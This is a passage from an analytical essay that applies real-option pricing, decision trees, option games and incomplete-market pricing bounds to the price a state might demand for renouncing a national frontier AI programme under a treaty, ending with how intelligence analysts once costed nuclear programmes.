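The stages of a programme are years apart, so the state has to discount. Companies often use a single rate that includes a premium for risk. *Using Binomial Decision Trees to Solve Real-Option Valuation Problems* (Brandão, Dyer and Hahn, 2005) explains that each chance to stop or expand in a tree changes the project's risk, so a rate that suited the project without those choices is no longer right.

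Gertner and Rosenfield's example shows the size of the error. A share costs $100. It has a 0.8 chance of rising to $125 and a 0.2 chance of falling to $80, so its expected return is 16 per cent. An option on it pays $25 if the share rises and nothing if it falls, or $20 on average. With interest at 10 per cent, copying the option's payoff costs $15.15, which implies a discount rate of 32 per cent for the option. An analyst who applied the share's 16 per cent would value the option at $17.24.

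When no traded asset matches the risks of a state's programme, Smith recommends using probabilities to account for risk and the riskless interest rate to account for the passage of time. The tree already includes the chance that the research fails, so a higher discount rate would count it twice. *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems* (Smith, 2005) describes a mixed version for projects that are partly exposed to markets. The analyst takes risk-neutral probabilities from market prices for risks that investors can hedge, such as the oil price, and uses honest estimates for everything else. A state might use market prices for electricity risk and its own estimates for the success of a training method. The approach goes back to *Valuing Risky Projects*, by Smith and Nau, which showed that option pricing and decision analysis must agree when analysts apply both correctly.

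The choice of discount rate can matter as much as any estimate in the tree. Borison values a natural gas field at two rates, using the same expert judgements about the amount of gas and its price. Buying and developing the field immediately is worth $147 million after costs at 13 per cent, the average rate for oil and gas companies. It is worth $299 million in a tree that uses the riskless rate. For the AI programme, if two years pass between stages, the value given up by renouncing before the research is 4.7 at a rate of 3 per cent and 2.6 at 10 per cent.

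A riskless rate is right only if the state judges gambles by their average outcome. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) shows how to drop that assumption by working backwards with the decision-maker's own utility function, which gives extra weight to losses if the decision-maker is cautious. Suppose a government has an exponential utility function, which is a standard choice, and is indifferent between doing nothing and an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 49. It would decline to start the AI programme, and its price for renouncing would be zero. A small state might have reason to be this cautious, but a great power for which 12 is a trivial sum does not.

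### Invented precision

The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the cluster's chance of success is 0.4 or 0.2, and the difference decides whether the state is owed anything. The National Research Council's committee likewise worried that its own experts might be unable to tell a chance of 0.1 from one of 0.01, which would change the expected value of a possible benefit of 1,000 from 100 to 10. The committee still endorsed decision trees after the six trials, and recommended hiring a trained analyst to help the experts split a very small probability into several larger ones. The AI tree does this by multiplying probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 to get an 8 per cent chance of a large gain.

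Values are no easier to estimate than probabilities. The committee knew of no study that had quantified how oil imports affect American foreign relations, and it advised panels to report oil and gas savings in physical units instead of putting a money value on energy security. Much of the 200 in the AI tree would be security benefits that are equally hard to value in money.

Option formulas have the same weakness, although it is harder to see. In their example of an oil project, Brandão and colleagues used a volatility of 46.6 per cent, which made the options to sell out or buy out a partner worth about $40 million. Smith reworked the example and found that 25.5 per cent fitted the project's cash flows better, which reduced the options' value to less than $20 million.

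Decision analysts reply to the objection with ranges. The simplest method is to change one input at a time and rank the inputs by how far each moves the answer. The result is known as a tornado chart, because the bars narrow towards the bottom. For the AI programme, changing each input by half in either direction gives:

| Input | Range | Price at the low end | Price at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
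| Large yield | 100 to 300 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Chance that the cluster succeeds | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Chance of the large yield | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Chance that the research succeeds | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.9 | 9.7 |
| Cost of the cluster | 5 to 15 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Cost of the final stage | 20 to 60 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Cost of the research | 1 to 3 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Small yield | 10 to 30 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

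A ministry that wants a better estimate should spend little effort on the research budget and none on the small yield, since the state would cancel the final stage in that case. Unfortunately, accountants can't look up the inputs at the top of the table.

Changing one input at a time understates the problem if the errors all run in the same direction, as they will when all the experts are enthusiastic about the programme. The correct price is zero if they are ten percentage points too optimistic about each of the three chances, and 16 if they are ten points too pessimistic.

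If experts won't commit to a single number, the state can use a range throughout the calculation. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) extends the standard method, which works only with precise probabilities, to imprecise ones. The National Academies' guidance handles the largest uncertainties more simply. It has panels calculate benefits under three scenarios for energy prices and carbon limits and show the results side by side, without averaging them. A state could do the same for scenarios in which its main rival does or doesn't join the treaty. For *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty* (2021), Milford, Henrion and colleagues interviewed experts about the possible results of American energy research, and they discuss how to explain uncertain results to different audiences.

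Gertner and Rosenfield warn that a decision tree with many sources of uncertainty becomes unwieldy, and Smith calculates that one with thirty periods, each allowing a move up or down, would have more than a billion nodes. Analysts therefore have to judge which few uncertainties matter enough to include, and the ranges they give for their estimates will not reveal that judgement.

The larger difficulty in a negotiation is that the estimates come from the state being paid to renounce. The paying states have no reason to accept its figure of 0.4, and if they believe the figure is 0.2, they will offer nothing to a state that wants 5.8. With a tree, both sides can at least see which number they disagree about. They could then tie part of the payment to later evidence about that number, such as by paying more if similar clusters succeed in countries outside the treaty.

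## The case against treating a sovereign programme as an option

The pricing formula and the decision tree both assume that a state will stop a programme once continuing is no longer worthwhile. Without that assumption, the AI programme in the tree was worth −33.6 instead of 5.8. Sceptics doubt that large organisations stop so readily. They also doubt that a state owns its opportunity the way an investor owns an option, since rivals can take the opportunity away or change its value.

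### Why a failed programme may carry on

In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) contrast holding a share option with developing a new technology. The holder of a share option cannot make the share more valuable and can see its market price whatever they do, so they wait and see. A company developing a new technology has to "act and see", because it learns mainly from its own work, and that work also changes what the project could become.

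A sovereign technology programme has no obvious stopping point. Tests can show that a technology works but not that it never will, so a missed milestone shows only that the engineers didn't get there with the time and money they had. By then the work may also have turned up an unplanned use for the technology, which becomes the new reason to continue. There is usually no expiry date to force a decision either.

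People within a company also have different stakes in whether a project ends. An executive with many projects can drop one without much harm, but closing it may end the careers of the managers who run it. Adner and Levinthal heard of one technology firm whose staff called a group of projects "death row" because the firm had formally marked them for closure but kept postponing it.

This matters for valuation because paying in instalments doesn't make a project an option. Being able to stop paying does. Suppose that in the AI tree the large cluster fails, and its engineers ask for another 10 to try again. Success would put the state in a position worth 64, so a second attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 10/64, or about 16 per cent. The failure is evidence about that chance, but it can't prove that the chance is below 16 per cent, and the people who know most about it are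 the ones asking for the money. If the government pays for two more clusters that never had any prospect of working, the programme as a whole is worth

5.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = −0.2,

where 0.5 × 0.6 is the chance that the research succeeds and the first cluster fails. A state with that habit shouldn't start the programme, and gives up nothing by renouncing it.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the goals, deadlines and grounds for closure at the outset. The drawback is that the company must then pass up useful discoveries it makes along the way. They conclude that option reasoning suits a well-specified investment, such as a foreign factory or a licence, better than open-ended development. A programme to build one type of reactor might be specified well enough, but a frontier AI programme probably wouldn't be, because its developers keep finding new uses for what they build.

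### The replies

The journal printed three replies and a rejoinder in the same issue. In one reply, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that stopping is only one kind of flexibility, since a company can also change a project's scale or design it for several later uses. On their definition, an investment lacks option value only if it creates no future choices and gives no preferential access to later opportunities, so a project with an open mandate should have more option value than a narrow one. They also think it unwise to decide at the start, when managers know least, what would justify closing a project.

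McGrath and colleagues list other ways to end a project, such as replacing its champion, announcing a spending limit, or having different people start projects and evaluate them. McGrath had advised a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard. The team switched to small jobs for paying customers, and the company later closed the separate venture cheaply and folded the work into an existing business. McGrath and colleagues blame disasters such as the Iridium satellite phone network and London's Millennium Dome on managers who didn't apply option reasoning with enough discipline. This defence of the theory may be fair, but it helps little in pricing a renunciation, because the price depends on how the state would actually behave.

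Another reply, from Kogut and Kulatilaka's *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004), is that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because those that ignore options do badly in the long run. But competition eliminates companies much faster than it eliminates governments. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that escalation, meaning putting more resources into a failing course of action, is likely mainly in organisations other than unregulated profit-making firms. A national weapons or AI programme is very unlike such a firm.

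In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) complained that their critics had reduced the problem to one of implementation. In their view, an investment that opens up a known set of follow-on projects differs from an experiment that leads to new ones, and rules that make stopping easier have a strategic drawback. According to *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, the replies left the impression that the sceptics had won the debate, and the use of real options in management research began to stagnate. The paper tries to revive the theory by treating it as the optimisation of a sequence of decisions, allowing for learning, organisational constraints and bias.

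Some apparent failures to stop are also sensible. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes a "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs. The AI tree showed the same thing, since the programme became more valuable with each stage completed. *Real Options: Taking Stock and Looking Ahead* (Li, James, Madhavan and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments in which people ran a simulated marketing business. Those who received more variable feedback took longer to quit and invested more often. Both option theory and the psychology of escalation predict this result. An observer would have the same trouble telling whether a government that persists with a programme is using its option well or failing to use it.

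A richer model can include a reluctance to stop if the analyst can estimate how strong it is, as the two wasted clusters show. But an analyst can't put goals that nobody has thought of in a tree. Those goals might turn out to be worth more than the original purpose, or they might just keep a bad programme alive, so the estimate could be too high or too low. I think this rules out a precise price for an open-ended programme.

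### Rivals who can end the opportunity

A financial option belongs to its holder by contract. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, points out that most real options carry no such guarantee, because another firm may act first and spoil the opportunity.

The simplest way to allow for this is to add a chance of sudden collapse, as McDonald and Siegel did. Let λ be the yearly chance that a rival ends the opportunity for a state that hasn't built yet. The holder of the option now needs a return of λ on top of the interest rate r to make up for the risk of losing everything, so the equation for the option's value becomes

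½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − (r + λ)F = 0.

In the formula for β, 2r/σ² becomes 2(r + λ)/σ² and nothing else changes. With interest and payout rates of 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, β was 2. If λ is 20 per cent, the new term is 2 × 0.24/0.04 = 12, and

β = ½ + √(¼ + 12) = 4.

The state should therefore build when the programme is worth 4/3 of its cost I, or 1.33I, where before it would have waited for 2I. The option on a programme with zero NPV falls from 0.25I to

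(1.33I − I) × (1/1.33)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.11I.

For a programme that costs 100 and is worth 100 today, other values of λ give:

| Yearly chance that a rival ends the opportunity | β | Build when the programme is worth | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 200 | 25 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 146 | 14 |
| 20% | 4 | 133 | 11 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 121 | 7 |

These figures assume that a state which has already built loses nothing when the rival arrives, and that investors would ask no premium for bearing this risk. If a state ignored a 20 per cent risk and waited for 200, its option would be worth only 6.

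Rivals also change how a pause affects the value of the state's option. Without rivals, a five-year promise not to build reduces that value by about 0.3. With a 20 per cent yearly risk from a rival outside the treaty, the loss is about 4, because the state can't build during the years when it is most likely to still have the chance. But if the treaty also stops the rival for those five years, the option is worth about 17 on signing, compared with 11 without a treaty, so the state would gain from the pause and need no compensation.

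An option model can easily incorporate this version of the problem if the analyst can estimate λ. But *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) notes that this version doesn't explain why the rival arrives when it does. A rival state decides when to enter by making the same calculation.

### Building first because the other side might

Suppose two identical states could each build the programme, and whoever builds first gets everything. Each would like to wait until the programme is worth 200. But if one plans to build at 200, the other does better by building at 199, and so on down to 100, where building gains nothing. The option, worth 25 to a state with no rival, is then worth nothing to either. Weeds concludes that in such a race the value of delay disappears and the NPV rule is right.

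Frank Smets studied a milder case in 1991, in which the loser can still enter later. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues set out a simplified version of the model. Suppose the programme is worth V to a state that has it alone and V/2 to each state if both have it, with β equal to 2 again. The reasoning starts with the follower, the state that builds later. It waits until its half is worth 200, so it builds when V reaches 400. Being the follower is therefore worth 100 × (V/400)² today. The leader has the whole of V until then and loses 200 when the follower arrives, so leading is worth

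V − 100 − 200 × (V/400)².

Leading and following are equally good when V is 133. Below that, each state would rather let the other go first, and just above it each would rather lead. One of them therefore builds when V reaches 133, well before the 200 at which a state on its own would build. If V is 100 today, each state's option is worth about 6.

The value a state gives up by renouncing then depends on who else has renounced. If both states sign together, each gives up about 6. If one has already renounced for good, the other has no rival and its option is worth 25. If governments collect signatures one at a time, the last state to sign could therefore give up about four times as much as the first.

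Competition doesn't always make firms invest sooner. In the patent race that Weeds models, the first firm to invest starts the race and its rival soon follows, so for some values of the parameters both firms wait longer than a firm on its own would. States might show the same restraint without a treaty, as long as neither expects the other to move first. Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of property developers, which Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues also describe, shows how restraint can end badly. Because buildings take years to finish, developers may all start at once even as demand is falling.

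Researchers disagree about how much rivalry reduces the value of waiting. Grenadier (2002) found that competition "drastically erodes" it. Robert Novy-Marx used a model in which firms differ in size to challenge the claim that this value keeps eroding as the number of competitors grows. In Peter Kort and Grzegorz Pawlina's two-firm model, a firm with a large enough cost advantage needn't fear pre-emption and can wait as if it had no rival. Bart Lambrecht and William Perraudin found that firms that don't know each other's costs, like states with secret programmes, invest somewhere between the NPV threshold and the threshold for a firm without rivals.

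Option games can therefore account for pre-emption, but the same figures can lead to more than one outcome, so the analyst may have to report a range. Adner and Levinthal add that the results are very sensitive to parameters nobody can measure accurately for important strategic opportunities. The single-owner formula is worse, because where a close rival could build first, it can give a value of 25 for an option worth 6 or nothing.

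### A programme that changes its own value

Exercising a share option hardly affects the company, but a state that starts a weapons or AI programme may cause its rivals to start or speed up their own, which would make its own programme worth less. In the 150-or-50 example, suppose that a rival would respond to construction by building too, cutting the better outcome from 150 to 110. The option's value then falls from 25 to ½ × 10 = 5.

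Whether early investment is worthwhile depends on how rivals respond. Li and colleagues note that a company may do better to wait if competitors would retaliate with a price war, even when investing early would give it an advantage. In a more general framework by Han Smit and Lenos Trigeorgis, which Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues summarise, early investment works best when it is aggressive if rivals would retreat, and inoffensive if they would respond in kind. A government considering an AI programme would have to judge whether its main rival is likely to give up or to double its budget.

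If a rival builds an arsenal in response to a state's programme, the rival will probably keep the arsenal after the state cancels. A rival might even attack the programme's facilities. The state could therefore lose far more than it has spent, so the programme doesn't meet the condition that an option's losses are limited.

A decision tree can include a rival's responses as branches, with their costs at the end of each path, and an option game can show which response is in the rival's interest. The pricing formula can't do either as it stands, because it takes the movements of V as given. The sceptics' objection therefore rules out the simple formula but not the other methods, though analysts using them must also estimate the rival's intentions.

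### When giving up a choice is worth something

A share option is never worth less than zero, because its holder can ignore it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an option can have negative value when other people react to what it lets its holder do. For example, a negotiator who has visibly lost the power to make concessions may get a better deal than one who can still make them.

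The same reasoning can favour renunciation. Suppose a state has an option worth 25 and a rival that will build its own programme out of fear for as long as the state keeps the option. The rival's programme would leave the state 30 worse off. If the state renounces and the rival believes it, the rival won't build. Keeping the option is then worth 25 − 30 = −5, so the state should renounce without compensation and be willing to spend up to 5 on inspections that make its promise believable. If the rival would build regardless, the state gives up the 25 without preventing the loss of 30.

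Commitment can also be a reason to build. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* describes it as well established that an irreversible investment can influence competitors' behaviour in ways that benefit the investor. A state that has visibly sunk money into a programme may persuade others that they would be entering too late. Waiting forfeits that effect, and a model without rivals would miss the loss and count the delay only as added flexibility.

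A game-theoretic model that includes what the rival believes and how it would respond can show that a state is better off without its option. The pricing formula can't, because it never returns a negative number. This may be the sceptics' most useful point for a negotiator, because it implies that some states might renounce their programmes without compensation if they could be sure their rivals would believe them.

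### The government that will use the option

McDonald and Siegel's formula assumes that the owner will build at the right moment. For a state, that moment may come long after the present government has left office. If its successor would never build, the option on the 150-or-50 programme is worth nothing. The option is also worth nothing if the successor would build whether the programme is worth 150 or 50, because the gain of 50 and the loss of 50 cancel out. If the successor is equally likely to build only if the programme is worth 150 or to build regardless, the option is worth 12.5.

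Greater uncertainty usually makes an option more valuable, but poor judgement can reverse this effect. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* (2018) models biased decision-makers who learn from noisy signals. In this model, greater uncertainty can make committing to a course better than staying flexible. A state whose governments tend to misread the evidence therefore can't assume that a more volatile programme entitles it to more compensation for giving the programme up.

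An analyst can handle a successor's mistakes by adding branches to the tree, but disagreement about aims is harder to handle. Suppose the present government believes that the programme would do harm worth 40 if its opponents ever ran it, while the opponents believe that it would do good worth 60. If the opponents have an even chance of taking office and building, the present government should be willing to pay up to 20 to close off the option, while the opponents would want 30 to give it up. Both calculations are correct, and no option model can determine which figure is the option's value to the state.

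The method can still value the option for each government separately, but it can't give a single price for a country whose parties want different things. A treaty partner needs only the government in office to sign, but may later face one that thinks the country sold its option too cheaply. That is a reason to spread the compensation over many years, so that each new government has something to lose by resuming the programme.

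## Whether a price exists when nothing comparable is traded

Even a state with settled aims and good judgement may have no single price at which to give up its programme. Risk-neutral pricing gave a single figure of 25 for the 150-or-50 programme only because a traded asset, or mix of assets, matched the programme in every case. Without such a twin, investors can't copy the option's payoff, so traders can't profit if a minister prices the option at 10 or 40 instead.

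Most of what a state wants from a strategic programme has no traded equivalent. No exchange lists a share that pays out when a rival decides not to attack, or when a government can refuse a demand it would otherwise have had to accept. The price of the state's own bonds may respond to such events, but it also responds to inflation, taxes and much else. Survival is harder still to price, because a hedge pays only money, and a state that has lost its independence can't buy it back.

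A market is incomplete when some payoff cannot be reproduced by any combination of traded assets. The prices of traded assets can still bound that payoff's value, though the bounds may be wide.

### A price between 0 and 40

Suppose the interest rate is zero and a traded asset costs 50 and will be worth either 80 or 30. After all costs, a programme will pay the state either 100 or nothing if the asset rises, and nothing if it falls. The asset might be a basket of technology shares that rises when AI proves valuable, while the state's payoff also depends on whether its own engineers succeed.

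An investor can buy two units of the asset with 40 of their own money and 60 borrowed. If the asset rises, the units are worth 160, which leaves 100 after repaying the loan. If it falls, they are worth 60, which leaves nothing. This holding always pays at least as much as the programme, so nobody should pay more than 40 for the programme. The programme never costs its owner anything, so nobody should pay to get rid of it. No price between 0 and 40 gives traders a riskless profit.

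The formula for risk-neutral probabilities gives the same range. With u = 1.6, d = 0.6 and R = 1, the probability of a rise is 0.4. Market prices don't determine how that 0.4 is divided between success and failure of the technology. If all of it goes to success, the programme is worth 40, and if none does, it is worth nothing.

Without a related traded asset, only the programme's best and worst payoffs limit the price, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 100. A related asset rules out more than half of that range, but the paying states could still offer 1 and the renouncing state could still demand 39, and both figures would be consistent with market prices.

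### Market prices for some risks, judgement for the rest

*Valuing Oil Properties* (Smith and McCardle, 1998) applied Smith and Nau's mixture of market prices and the owner's estimates to an oil property in west Texas. The owner could hedge the oil price with futures, but no security had a payoff that depended on how fast the property produced oil.

The calculation works backwards. For each possible market outcome, the analyst replaces the unhedgeable risks with the certain sum the owner would accept instead. The analyst then averages those sums using risk-neutral probabilities and discounts the result at the riskless rate.

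Suppose the engineers have an even chance of success if the asset rises, and the state values gambles at their average payoff. The programme is then worth 50 after a rise and 0.4 × 50 = 20 today. As before, a minister's own view of whether the asset will rise makes no difference. But a minister who thinks the engineers have an 80 per cent chance would value the programme at 32 today, so the two sides would still have to agree on the engineers' chance of success.

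Smith and McCardle assume that the owner can trade securities freely and at no cost, and that every risk is either fully hedgeable or private. The owner's attitude to risk must follow an exponential utility function, or the project can't be separated from the owner's other investments. They also assume that future security prices are independent of the owner's current private information. An oil company can probably meet the last condition, but a state whose secret AI programme has just succeeded may know something that will move technology shares everywhere.

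The market's probability of 0.4 is right only for an owner that can bet against it by trading. If a government would never speculate in technology shares and believes the asset has a 70 per cent chance of rising, it should value the programme at 0.7 × 50 = 35.

### Five methods and one gas field

Borison's two valuations of a gas field, which used different discount rates, are part of a comparison of five methods. A firm can buy and develop the field now for $175 million, pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years, or do neither. The table shows the gain from each purchase, net of its initial cost, in millions of dollars.

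| Method | Buy now | Buy the option | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the field as one-twelfth of Newfield, a listed gas company | −18 | −1 | Neither |
| Put the analyst's own estimates into the option formula | 50 | 51 | Option |
| Use the project's own NPV as its twin | 147 | 93 | Buy now |
| Use a decision tree throughout | 299 | 280 | Buy now |
| Combine market prices with judgement, as Smith and Nau propose | 50 | 105 | Option |

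Some of the spread comes from the inputs. The first two methods use the field's proved reserves of 100 billion cubic feet, and the last three use the geologists' average estimate of 145 billion. But even among the last three, the values for buying now range from 50 to 299. Borison prefers the combined method, accepts the decision tree as an approximation for investments dominated by private risk, and rejects the first three.

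Copeland and Antikarov (2005), in *Real Options: Meeting the Georgetown Challenge*, defended using a project's own NPV without flexibility as the best available substitute for a traded twin, which most corporate projects lack. Borison had objected that an analyst using this approach would value a holding of IBM shares by forecasting IBM's business instead of looking up the share price. Smith was more sympathetic, finding the assumption reasonable if the aim is to estimate what a project would sell for if it were traded. That aim is sensible for a company with shareholders, but a state isn't selling shares in its programme. If the programme's own NPV serves as the twin, the other governments will still argue about the estimate that market prices were supposed to replace.

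Arnold and Shockley (2010) argue in *Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* that anyone who rejects option pricing because a project isn't traded must also reject NPV as a guide for managers. For shareholders to agree that managers should maximise NPV, markets must offer no riskless profits, traded securities must be able to reproduce the project's cash flows, and the project must be too small to change the economy's total consumption much.

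This is a strong defence of option pricing for a factory. For a national AI programme, the same argument gives a state reason to distrust both option pricing and an NPV based on market discount rates, because no securities reproduce the programme's security benefits and its supporters expect it to change the whole economy. Where the conditions fail, Arnold and Shockley instead have each investor work out their own gain or loss, and managers weight the answers by ownership. The equivalent for a state would be closer to voting on the programme than to pricing it.

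### Ruling out deals that are too good

Buying the programme for 1 would be a very good bet, though not a riskless profit. Černý and Hodges, in *The Theory of Good-Deal Pricing in Financial Markets*, give the example of a free claim that earns $1,000 or loses $1 with equal chance. Traders would presumably compete for such a claim until it was no longer free. Cochrane and Saá-Requejo (1996), in *Beyond Arbitrage*, narrow the range of prices by excluding those that would offer too high a Sharpe ratio, which is the expected gain above the riskless return divided by its standard deviation. The resulting limits are called good-deal bounds.

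Suppose the asset has an even chance of rising, and the engineers have an even chance of success if it does. The asset's expected gain is 5 and its standard deviation is 25, so its Sharpe ratio is 0.2. If no combination of the asset and the programme may have a ratio above 0.4, twice the asset's own, the range shrinks from 0–40 to about 8–32. With a limit of 0.3, it shrinks to about 12–28. With a limit of 0.2, only 20 remains, which is the value Smith and Nau's method gives.

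Someone has to choose that maximum, which is justified on the grounds that traders would quickly buy anything better. Nobody can buy part of a national weapons programme, so trading wouldn't correct a price that was far too low. Bayraktar and Young (2007), in *Pricing Options in Incomplete Equity Markets via the Instantaneous Sharpe Ratio*, offer an interpretation that suits a negotiation better. The lower bound is what a buyer would pay, and the upper bound is what a seller would charge, if each wanted a fixed reward per unit of risk that it couldn't hedge.

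### Why the two sides may not agree

The same gap between buyer and seller appears in indifference pricing, which starts from each party's attitude to risk. Henderson and Hobson (2004), in *Utility Indifference Pricing*, define the buyer's price as the most the buyer can pay for a claim without lowering their expected utility. The seller's price is the least the seller can accept for providing the claim without lowering theirs. In both cases the party makes the best use it can of the traded assets.

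The cautious government in the decision-tree example was indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 49. After a rise in the asset, it values an even chance of receiving 100 at 38, not its expected value of 50. The programme is therefore worth 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 today, and an equally cautious buyer would pay the same.

Now suppose that the programme is a form of insurance. If the asset rises, there is an even chance of a danger that would cost the state 100 unless the programme averts it. The benefit is again 100 or nothing, with the same probabilities. But if the state renounces, it faces an even chance of losing 100 after a rise, and it would pay 62 to remove that risk. Its minimum price is now 0.4 × 62 = 24.8, while an equally cautious buyer would pay only 15.2 for the same payoff as a gamble, so they can't agree on a price even though they agree on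 every probability.

A treaty can still succeed, because the paying states are paying to avoid the harm the programme might do them, not to acquire it. If that harm would be 100 in the same circumstances, they would pay up to 24.8, just enough to meet the state's demand. If it would be 50, they would pay only up to 11.2. Anthropelos and Žitković (2008), in *On Agent's Agreement and Partial-Equilibrium Pricing in Incomplete Markets*, derive the exact conditions for agreement over an indivisible claim when both parties are cautious and already bear risks they can't trade.

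Henderson and Hobson acknowledge that explicit results exist for only a few models, mostly with exponential utility, and that people may be unable to say how risk-averse they are. Governments might also misstate their risk aversion to raise the price they can ask for renouncing a programme. A state would want to seem less risk-averse if the programme is a gamble and more risk-averse if it is insurance.

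### When volatility lowers the price

Volatility raised the value of the earlier options because the state could see the outcome before paying to build. It can lower the value when the state learns the outcome only afterwards and can't hedge the risk.

Suppose the state in the 150-or-50 example sees only a forecast of 150 or 50 before spending the 100. After the state builds the programme, it turns out to be worth a fixed amount more or less than the forecast, with equal probability.

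| Later surprise, up or down | Option's value to a state that judges by averages | Option's value to the cautious government |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 17 |
| 100 | 25 | 3 |
| 110 | 25 | 0 |

In the last row, the cautious government wouldn't build even after a good forecast, so it gives up nothing by renouncing. A frontier AI programme may have a lot of this late uncertainty, because a state might not learn how much a system adds to its security until it has one.

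An imperfect twin can also change when the owner should invest. Çetinkaya and Thiele report Vicky Henderson's 2004 result that, without a perfect twin, the option to invest is worth less and the owner should invest at a lower threshold. Waiting is less attractive when the owner bears risk it can't hedge.

### When the state doesn't trust its own probabilities

The cautious government knew that its engineers had an even chance, but a real government might be able to say only that the chance lies between 30 and 70 per cent. Economists call this ambiguity, and often model it by assuming that the decision-maker plans for the worst probability in the range.

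If the state otherwise judges by averages, the programme is then worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 as a gamble. It is worth 0.4 × 70 = 28 as insurance, because an unprotected state's worst case is that the danger is likely. Ambiguity therefore lowers the price of a gamble and raises the price of insurance.

Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki applied the worst-case rule to irreversible investment in 2007. The firm in their model knows the volatility of its profits but is unsure of their growth rate. The earlier programme with zero NPV, whose option is worth 25 at a volatility of 20 per cent, would bring in 4 a year at present, with no expected growth. The state should build it when the yearly benefit reaches 8.

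If growth could be anywhere from −2 to +2 per cent a year, the state plans for −2. The programme is then worth about 67 and the option between 5 and 6. The state waits to build until the yearly benefit reaches about 9.5. More volatility and more ambiguity both delay building, but volatility raises the price of renouncing, while ambiguity lowers it. A government that cites uncertainty as a reason for more compensation should therefore say which kind it means. The worst-case rule is very pessimistic because it ignores the better possibilities, and the state still has to choose the range.

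### Whether a state can ignore risk

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government can judge a public investment by its average outcome, because it spreads the risk over so many taxpayers. If they are right, much of this caution is misplaced.

Suppose a country of 10 million people takes an even chance of gaining or losing $10 billion, which is $1,000 per citizen. If each citizen would only just accept an even chance of gaining $50,000 or losing about $24,500, each would pay roughly $10 to avoid their share of the country's risk. That adds up to $100 million, or 1 per cent of the stake. In a country of 100 million, each share is $100 and each citizen would pay about 10 cents, for a total of $10 million. The cost of risk per person falls with the square of their share, so the total shrinks as the population grows.

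The argument requires that each person bear only a small share of the risk and that the outcome be unrelated to their other income. Money wasted on a failed research stage roughly meets these conditions. Defeat or the loss of independence does not, because each citizen's loss is the same however large the population is. If the gamble would make every person better or worse off by the equivalent of $10,000, each would pay about $1,000 to avoid it. That comes to $10 billion in a country of 10 million people and $100 billion in a country of 100 million. Anthony Fisher made the same objection about environmental damage in 1973.

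A great power can therefore ignore the risk of wasting 12 on research and a computing cluster, but its size gives it no reason to ignore risks to its security.

### AI shares and computing prices as partial twins

Shares in AI companies might still narrow the range, as the asset did in the 0-to-40 example, but how much depends on how closely they track the programme. In Bayraktar and Young's model, if their correlation is ρ, the best hedge leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the standard deviation. The fraction is 87 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, 71 per cent at 0.7, and still 44 per cent at 0.9. Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because a national programme has no price history to compare with the shares.

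Even the direction in which a share price moves relative to a programme's value is uncertain. Borison points out that a textile mill may lose value when its competitors' shares rise, if they are succeeding at its expense. On 27 January 2025, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent as investors reacted to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The same news probably raised estimates of what a Chinese national programme could achieve. One day's trading can't establish a correlation, but it suggests that a share which tracks an American programme could move in the opposite direction to the value of a Chinese one.

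AI share prices reflect profits, and a system could give a state a large military advantage without earning its developer much. A treaty restricting frontier training would move these prices, so during negotiations they would partly reflect whether traders expected the talks to succeed.

The price of computing power is mainly a guide to the exercise cost and can mislead as a measure of AI's value. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, cost about $8 an hour in 2023 and about $2 in late 2024, yet Nvidia's share price more than doubled during 2024. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of a state's programme, but also the cost of its rivals' programmes.

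Computing and electricity prices would fit best into Smith and Nau's method as market estimates of what the programme will cost to build. But in the three-stage AI tree, the cluster's cost affected the price of renouncing much less than the chance of success did, and no market quotes that chance.

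## Which inputs can be estimated for a national frontier AI programme

A full valuation of the right to build a national AI programme needs eight inputs: the cost of each stage, the time to build, the chance of technical success, the value of success, the volatility of that value, the yearly loss from waiting, the discount rate, and the speed at which an idle programme falls behind. Some are much easier to estimate than others. An input is measurable if both sides of a negotiation could check it against records or prices. It is open to expert judgement if informed people could give a range that later events might prove wrong. An input has no defensible estimate if no later event could show who was right.

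### How the CIA costed nuclear programmes

Governments have long estimated the cost of each other's programmes. Alan B. Smith's *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a secret article from the mid-1960s that the CIA released in 1994, explains how American intelligence did this. One purpose was to judge whether the cost would deter a country from starting or expanding a weapons programme.

Analysts added up France's published budgets, annual reports and parliamentary papers and found total spending of 19 billion francs ($3.9 billion) for 1946 to 1964, of which they had to estimate only about 1 per cent. Dividing the total between weapons and civilian work was much harder. The defence budget supplied 6.5 billion francs and 2.5 billion was clearly civilian, which left 10 billion that served both. The analysts assigned 6 billion of this to weapons, but that figure depended heavily on their assumptions about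 each activity. Spending on a frontier AI programme would be even harder to divide, because one model can serve both civilian and military users.

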